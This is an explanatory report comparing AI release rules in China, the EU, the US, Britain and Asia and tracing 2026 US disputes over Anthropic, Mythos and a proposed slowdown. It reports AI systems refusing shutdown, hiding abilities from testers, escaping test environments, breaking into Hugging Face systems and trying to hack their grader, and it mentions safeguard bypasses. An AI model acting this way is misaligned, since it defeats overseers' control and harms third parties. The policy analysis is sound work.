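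An earlier study of 14 NATO air forces by Joseph Soeters and Peter Boer is more persuasive in one respect, because it compared organisations with a similar purpose. It also found more accidents where power distance was higher, even after controlling for mechanical failures. But 14 countries is a very small sample, and richer members may have trained their pilots better.

Korean Air's recovery is more informative, since the airline changed much faster than the country. Delta suspended its partnership with the airline in 1999, and President Kim Dae-jung, who said the country's credibility was at stake, stopped flying with it. In 2000 the company hired David Greenberg, a Delta executive, to run flight operations. He required better English, brought in outside trainers and promoted pilots on merit more than on seniority or military background. Korean Air has made well over a million departures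 since 1999 without a fatal crash. At its old rate, it would have lost about five aircraft in a million departures, and the chance of losing none would have been under 1%.

This is good evidence that something at the company affected safety, and that its pilots were not bound to crash because they were Korean. Deference may still have been part of the original problem, since the new training addressed it along with language and flying skill. The airline also bought newer aircraft, and South Korea strengthened its regulator after the FAA's downgrade in 2001, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

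## What do different governments require before an AI system is released?

AI has no equivalent of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that provides for common international standards in aviation. A company can offer a new chatbot to most of the world on the same day, but each government decides for itself what the company must show first. China requires official clearance before the public can use the chatbot. The European Union requires tests and documents but doesn't require permission for an ordinary chatbot. The United States has no federal licence for AI and Britain has no AI statute, so most duties in both countries come from individual US states or from laws on other subjects.

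### China's filing system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models built only for research or internal use. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as nearly any public chatbot could, its provider must complete a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Although this is formally a registration, officials test the chatbot themselves and can decline the filing, so it works as an approval. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had listed 346 services that had completed the process.

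The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard, sets basic safety requirements for these services and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but companies have good reason to follow it when they file. It grew out of a February 2024 technical document that shows how the testing works and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the country's image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights (such as privacy) and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice.

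Under the 2024 document, the company must write at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, ask the chatbot at least 1,000 of them and check the answers. At least 90% must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

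A test of 1,000 answers measures common failures well. If 10% of the answers are unacceptable, the margin of error is about two percentage points. But by the rule of three, even if all 1,000 were acceptable, the test would rule out only failure rates above 0.3%. That may be good enough for insults, but a single usable recipe for a nerve agent could be a disaster.

### The 2026 Framework and the gap on weapons

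TC260, the committee behind the 2024 document, also writes China's broadest official statement on AI risk. It released the third version on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped draft it under the CAC's guidance, according to the state news agency's report of the launch, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments to attack real systems. A new appendix covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The South Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (OhmyNews) compares the appendix to personnel management: each agent gets an identity, only the permissions it needs, human sign-off for dangerous operations and a formal exit procedure.

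The Framework also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. This could make an AI service less reliable, but listing it as a safety risk also turns a trade dispute with the United States into a safety problem, which suits China's national interest. State Security Minister Chen Yixin also listed foreign technology restrictions as an AI risk, in an article summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. They came fourth among his six risks, and threats to political security came first.

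Chinese officials know that AI could help people make weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that the previous Framework warned of nuclear, biological and chemical misuse and proposed keeping such material out of training data. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) adds that TC260 has called for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks. But the Framework is only advisory, and neither the Interim Measures nor the 31 listed risks mention help with chemical or biological weapons. A developer could therefore meet every threshold in the 2024 document without testing whether its chatbot gives such help.

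Some Chinese developers do such tests anyway. Shanghai AI Lab, working with the safety group Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme risks before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. The law may also expand, as China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio website, the CAC official Wang Zhiwei said that China urgently needed routine professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors and weak guardrails.

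### The European Union's product law

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and mostly regulates AI as a product. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It labels others "high-risk", including AI that screens job applicants, marks exams or serves as a safety component of a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must assess its dangers, check its training data, keep records, let humans oversee it and show that it is accurate enough. For most of the listed uses, the developer itself assesses whether the system meets these requirements.

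The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so a hiring program that runs reliably can still fail to comply if it treats women unfairly. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies must also assess how it would affect people's rights.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legislators said that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) also presents the amendment as part of a plan to make Europe more competitive. The two reasons are compatible, since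 companies would struggle to prove that they meet unfinished standards.

The delay gives developers a reason to release systems before the duties begin, because a system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. A hiring program released in November 2027 could therefore avoid rules that would apply to an identical program released two months later.

Since August 2025, rules have applied to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Their developers must document each model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice lists four dangers to assess: chemical, biological,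 radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Developers who reject the code must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Chatbots also had to start telling users that they are dealing with AI, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

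### A ban without a pass mark

The Digital Omnibus tightened the law in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to worldwide anger over nude images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced.

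The ban covers any system designed for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes. The developer must keep its filters in line with the best available practice and correct them when people get around them, but it does not have to make misuse impossible.

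China's test has a pass mark of 90%, but the EU's ban has no pass mark, so a European regulator must decide case by case what counts as adequate. This lets the standard rise with the technology but leaves developers less certain. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

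### American states and the missing federal licence

No US federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a chatbot. An executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to design a scheme for early access to the most capable models, but GCSP notes that the scheme is voluntary and that the order rejects mandatory licensing.

California has the most important state law on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report what their assessments found when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. No official checks a model before its release, and each company sets its own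 limits on risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The California law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The hypothetical medical chatbot from the start, which seriously harmed 20 people a year in separate conversations, would not meet this definition however long it stayed in use.

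New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Other state laws deal with narrower harms. A second California law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to prepare for users who express suicidal thoughts. Texas forbids AI systems built to encourage self-harm or crime, and Illinois forbids AI from providing therapy. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by algorithms, but legislators postponed it the following year.

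### Britain's existing regulators

British governments have left AI to each sector's regulators. Under a policy published in 2023, these regulators use their existing powers to apply five general principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. The data protection regulator supervises the use of personal information, Ofcom supervises online platforms and search services, and the medicines regulator supervises medical devices.

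This system works best when a product has a clear purpose. If a company sells a chatbot to diagnose disease, it is a medical device and must meet the rules for one. If the company sells the same model as a general assistant, the medical rules usually do not apply, even though many users will ask about their symptoms. European and American medical regulators face the same difficulty because they also look mainly at what the seller intends.

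Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with strong technical testers, examines frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. But it depends on companies for early access to closed models and can't block a release. It can examine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without the developer's help. The Straits Times reports that in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the controls of one of the institute's test environments.

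### The same chatbot in four places

Suppose a large company wants to release a general-purpose chatbot that can write text and edit photographs. It trained the underlying model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The table shows the requirements the company would face in December 2026.

| | Who must approve it | Which harms the developer must test for | Which outputs the law targets | Who can withdraw it |
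|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The CAC, through the filing | Political content, discrimination, commercial wrongs, violations of rights, unreliable answers in sensitive services | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and other unlawful content | The CAC and other authorities |
| European Union | Nobody | Systemic risks; the code names weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | Sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material | The Commission; national authorities in some cases |
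| United States | Nobody | In California, catastrophic risks from weapons, cyberattacks, AI crime and loss of control | Child sexual abuse material; publication of sexual images without consent | No AI regulator; courts and agencies under other laws |
| Britain | Nobody | None under an AI law; data protection and online safety law may require risk assessments | Child sexual abuse material; sexual images made without consent | No AI regulator; data protection officials or a court, on other grounds |

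If a user asks for an account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, a provider in China has to stop its chatbot from giving one. No AI law in the other three places forbids an answer, and an American ban would almost certainly violate the constitution's protection of free speech.

The EU and California require developers to consider, before release, the danger that someone will ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. Britain's testers might also check for this danger if the company agrees, and China's Framework encourages precautions against it. None of the four sets a maximum rate at which the chatbot may give useful answers to such requests, so the company's own judgement matters most.

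If someone uploads a classmate's photograph and asks the chatbot to undress her, the law applies in all four places, but at different points. EU law now makes the developer responsible for adequate safeguards. British law makes it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent. American federal law punishes people who publish the image and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a complaint. China's rules treat it as pornography and as a violation of the classmate's rights.

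The last column of the table is less clear-cut in practice, because an authority can remove a chatbot without an AI law. In March 2023, before the AI Act became law, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month.

### India, Japan and South Korea

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry told platforms to get government approval before releasing "under-tested" AI models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups protested. India's November 2025 guidelines rely mainly on existing law and voluntary measures. But platforms must label AI-generated content, and since February 2026 they have had only three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order.

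Japan passed an AI law in 2025 to promote research and use. Officials can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but the law contains no penalties.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is stricter. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in ten areas, including health care, hiring, loans and nuclear power, and requires developers of the largest models to manage their risks. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. OhmyNews reports that companies had made only about ten requests for a ruling on whether their product was high-impact, so the law's practical effect is hard to judge.

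### What African governments emphasise

Many African countries have a national AI strategy but no rules on release, so studying their priorities is more informative than comparing their statutes. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, as well as the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They rated each source by hand for tone and for how much weight it gave to development and to safety.

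All 14 strategies scored "high" on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored "high", five countries scored "medium" or "medium-high", and six scored "low": Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania. When governments discussed risks, they focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about the concentration of power or the loss of human oversight.

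Their explanation is mostly economic. Governments short of schools, clinics and electricity may postpone work on AI safety. But Iluobe and Selvan think this reasoning is incomplete, because some of the harms have already occurred. Altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. The two also suspect that large technology companies influence which problems governments take seriously.

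The ratings may be unreliable. Iluobe and Selvan report no check on whether a second reader would have given the same scores, and some scores fit their discussion badly. For example, they rate Ethiopia's strategy higher on safety than South Africa's, yet they place South Africa among the countries most concerned with governance and Ethiopia among those focused on adoption. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which look like the long-term risks that African governments supposedly ignore. American and European leaders also promote AI for growth, and Iluobe and Selvan rated only African governments, so their results can't show that African governments care less about safety than others do.

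### Lists of harms and methods of testing

The laws differ more over which harms to test for than over how to test. In China, Europe and California, the developer runs most of the tests. Its staff or contractors question the model, try to get around its safeguards and judge the results. GCSP identifies testing before release as the strongest point of agreement between the United States and China.

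The resemblance has limits, and the methods differ partly because the tests address different harms. A test of forbidden content measures how often a model gives a bad answer to a typical question. A test for weapons risk measures how much a determined person could achieve with the model's help, so it may need specialists, many attempts at the same problem and a comparison with people who have only a search engine. A pass mark of 90% makes sense for the first kind of test but not for the second.

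Governments also disagree about whom the developer has to convince. In China, the developer bears the burden of proof before the public gets access. A European developer must also test its system before release, but it doesn't have to wait for an official to agree with the results. In California, the developer must publish its reasoning, and the state has to show that the developer broke the law.

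The experts who advise these governments disagree less than the laws suggest. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. China's Framework, the European code, California's law and Britain's testers all deal with the possibility that humans lose control of an AI system. But a Chinese state-affiliated think tank that recognised this danger gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter on Chinese policy. The widest gap is between the concerns officials have written down and what they have made compulsory.

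### Culture, form of government or industrial position

China's political controls are easiest to explain by its form of government. A ruling party that bans organised opposition has an obvious reason to stop chatbots from encouraging it, and the CAC censored websites long before it regulated AI. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's language and cultural heritage but holds competitive elections, and the AI law its legislature passed in December 2025 has no filing system for chatbots and no list of forbidden political ideas. The comparison is imperfect because Taiwan's culture has also changed during decades of separation, but it suggests that Chinese tradition isn't needed to explain the mainland's controls.

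A country's position in the AI industry explains some of the remaining differences. China needs foreign chips, which helps explain its complaint about export controls. The EU has few frontier developers, so it could regulate them with little effect on its own companies, while the United States has the most to lose from a licensing system that delays its leading developers. But Japan also has few frontier developers and chose a law without penalties, and California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, regulates frontier models more strictly than most states without such companies.

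Much of what looks like national style comes from differences in legal powers. The AI Act resembles a product-safety law partly because its drafters relied on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which lets the Union harmonise rules for its single market. They could not simply have written a general criminal code for AI. In the United States, the Constitution limits how governments can regulate speech, and states can act when Congress does not. These differences help explain why the EU regulated the nudification product while Congress punished publication of the images, even though the public norm behind both laws was much the same.

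These laws are weak evidence of national character. California's requirement to publish safety plans fits Jasanoff's account of American trust in open challenge, and the British institute's hands-on tests fit her account of Britain's preference for demonstrations. But, as with modified crops, the theory could have been adjusted to fit the opposite result. The laws are also not independent expressions of three cultures, because legislators copy one another. New York modelled much of its law on California's, and South Korea adopted the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

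As with nuclear power, the rules have changed too fast for culture to explain. India reversed itself in two weeks. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill on frontier models in September 2024 and signed Senate Bill 53 a year later. The EU delayed its high-risk rules and added a new ban in the same amendment. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, said in its *AI Act* announcement that the delay was meant to provide legal certainty and that the ban would protect real people, "overwhelmingly women". Late standards and the Grok scandal explain those two decisions better than any lasting European attitude to risk.

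Culture may influence how officials apply these laws more than how the laws are worded. "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards could mean something different to a regulator in Dublin than to one in Warsaw, and Chinese officials have wide discretion to decide what harms the country's image. Researchers do not yet have the decisions they need to test this, because the European ban is only days old and there is no public record of why the CAC rejects filings.

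## What happens to AI safety rules when political interests change?

The United States is the clearest case of AI safety rules changing with political interests. Since January 2025, one administration has abandoned its predecessor's oversight of AI, brought back a voluntary version, and in effect forced a leading model off the market before allowing it back 18 days later. It then dismissed a call from AI companies for slower development and, two weeks later, signed a safety accord with several of them. A change of party explains only the first of these changes, since the same president was in office for all of them.

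### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test advanced models. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Three days later, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

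British ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They gave it a new team, shared with the interior ministry, to study the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and making child abuse images. The institute continued, much as before, to test whether AI models could help people with weapons and cyberattacks.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. But Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to take on a trade policy role by resisting foreign rules that burden American companies.

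In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions, and that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models. Both findings may well be right, but American officials who had accused their predecessors of censorship were now counting a model's political statements as a fault, as Chinese officials do under their filing system.

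The renaming therefore changed the institutes' testing methods less than it changed which harms they look for. British ministers could also defend the change as a division of labour, because other regulators already dealt with discrimination.

### The Pentagon and two limits on Claude

The US government's longest dispute with an AI company is over who decides what a model may refuse to do. The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025, and that September it insisted that they be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up every restriction except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

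On 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would cut Anthropic off. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The Defense Department gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Anthropic had held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

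The Pentagon argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier who decides which lawful operations its product will support. Commanders and elected officials answer for those operations, and a model that unexpectedly refuses a task could disrupt one. Anthropic replies that it stated its limits openly, which is not sabotage, and that officials were punishing it for its views on AI safety. The worry about reliability is a good reason to end a contract but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Anthropic's models, although some of what contractors produce ends up in military systems.

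Two courts have reached opposite results, largely because Hegseth relied on two statutes. One of them defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that a supplier enforcing its usage limits in good faith did not fit that definition. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk amounted to "unlawful retaliation". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

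The other statute covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse tasks, whatever the company's motive. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and did not disagree with the California ruling. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, was also nominated by a Republican president. She did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

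On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing the company's own warnings about frontier models (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

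Training a model to refuse certain tasks is a technical measure that Anthropic regards as a safeguard and the Pentagon regards as a defect. Further tests of Claude could not settle this disagreement, because both sides agree about what it refuses to do.

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

While the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic's next model changed the administration's view of AI risk. In April 2026 the company gave only about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). Attackers with a similar model might break into banks and hospitals faster than engineers could fix the software.

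Officials disagreed about how to respond. An early draft of an executive order would have made government vetting mandatory. Another draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Trump called off a signing in May because he feared that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. On 2 June, he signed a final version that cut the 90 days to 30.

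Under the order, agencies design a classified test of a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". A developer that has joined the scheme gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials also help choose those partners, but the order contains no criteria for the choice (Mondaq, 2026). The agency that houses the renamed American institute is only consulted.

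The scheme is voluntary, but Mondaq expected companies to feel some pressure to join because refusing might attract official scrutiny and damage their reputations. Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the scheme against such companies.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a few days after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a limited group, but with more safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. The directive was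 the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The department's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The government said the report came from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon (NDTV Profit, 2026). Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it had little obvious reason to invent a problem, though it also develops its own models.

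Anthropic disputed the evidence. Officials had described the weakness to the company only verbally, and the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that specialists already knew about. Anthropic said other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any bypass.

Anthropic also objected to the standard that officials seemed to be applying. People can get around every developer's safeguards in narrow ways, so a rule requiring a recall for one such weakness would halt nearly all new releases. Before the launch, the American and British governments, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a method that defeated them in every case. Anthropic had said at the launch that somebody probably would one day, so it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks and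 shut them down.

The objection to the standard is more persuasive than the objection to the evidence, which relies on Anthropic's judgment of its own product. The government published nothing that would let outsiders check either side's account. If officials tolerated no weakness at all, no current model could pass, yet they left GPT-5.5 on sale. A defender of the directive could reply that Fable was built on a more capable model, so a trick that exposed little in one demonstration might expose much more in another.

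Anthropic did not object to the power itself, and it wants a law that lets the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The Commerce Department acted within days of the launch but did not explain its reasons in writing.

In late June the government let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Officials therefore restored the model with fewer safeguards first, which suggests that they were at least as worried about who used the models as about how reliably the models refused dangerous requests.

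On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, four weeks after Trump issued an order disclaiming any approval requirement. In a letter reported by the Financial Times, he said the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Neither side described any technical change.

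| Decision in June 2026 | Known change in the model | Known new evidence | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of Fable 5 | New model with added safeguards | Weeks of testing by the company, governments and outside firms | Anthropic |
| Suspension on 12 June | None | Report of a way around some safeguards | Commerce Department |
| Partial return of Mythos 5 | None disclosed | None disclosed | US government |
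| End of controls on 30 June | None disclosed | About two weeks of unpublished joint analysis | Commerce Department |

Both the evidence and the decision-maker changed before the suspension. Somebody reported a weakness, and the Commerce Department took over a decision that had belonged to Anthropic. What changed before the controls ended is less clear. The company promised more monitoring, and Lutnick's mention of "alignment across the US Government" suggests that other agencies had to be persuaded. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown also reportedly replaced Amodei as its chief negotiator. Engineers may have fixed the weakness, but the public record does not show it. The American proposal to drop ALARA from radiation rules was easier to interpret because the evidence had hardly changed.

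Given the Pentagon lawsuits, retaliation may have been an unstated motive for the administration's order to Anthropic. But later in June OpenAI, which had no such dispute, accepted a similar request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at first. That makes retaliation less likely to be the main cause. It doesn't rule retaliation out, because OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order.

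The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by its deadline of 1 August. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Officials invited companies to a meeting about it the following week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). In September they still had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

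Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because publishing them could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rules about who decides and on what grounds, which were the points in dispute in June, because a developer cannot use a secret rule to challenge an arbitrary decision.

### The dispute over slowing down

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents of its own. On 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

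Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly building its own successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The other was that the OpenAI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

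He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

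Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within days. Trump rejected it on 13 September, saying that the critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Business Day, *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks*, 2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty rules would let China win the AI race, while the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries demanded immediate action.

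Trump's two claims do different work. Suppose that slowing down would reduce a country's chance of winning by *a* and the chance of a disaster by *b*. If coming second would cost *V* and the disaster would cost *L*, slowing down is worthwhile when

*b* × *L* > *a* × *V*

A slowdown that cuts the chance of winning by ten percentage points and the chance of disaster by one is worthwhile only if the disaster is more than ten times as bad as coming second. If "whoever wins AI wins", then *V* is very large, which is a judgement about the national interest. If the disasters are "things that won't happen", then *b* is zero and no slowdown is worth even a small loss. The July incidents are evidence against this second, factual claim, though they caused little damage and cannot show how likely a catastrophe is.

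The formula leaves out how a rival would respond. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The preprint treats the race as a game between a leader and a laggard. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard in the model stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but a shortage of chips does not have the same effect. If this is right, sharing with China evidence of dangerous incidents might achieve more than the export controls that Amodei wants.

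Any agreement would also be hard to check. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests banned explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. A data centre training a more powerful model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

### Who gains from a warning?

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former chief adviser on AI, told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission. He thought they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and he accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture through rules that would hold back newer competitors. Trump complained instead that the regulation would bankrupt its own supporters, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. These complaints conflict,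 since the same rules are unlikely to both entrench the leading companies and ruin them.

Sacks's suspicion has some basis. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheaper Chinese models were catching up. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites a Mozilla estimate that models with public weights were only about four months behind the leading closed ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the appeal "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many of the companies' fears are genuine but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

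A warning can be true even if the company giving it has a commercial motive. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated the OpenAI incident, so the evidence does not come only from companies that want to sell shares. The warnings have also had drawbacks for the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would delay its share offering until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and the think tank supporting the Pentagon used Anthropic's own statements about risk against it in court.

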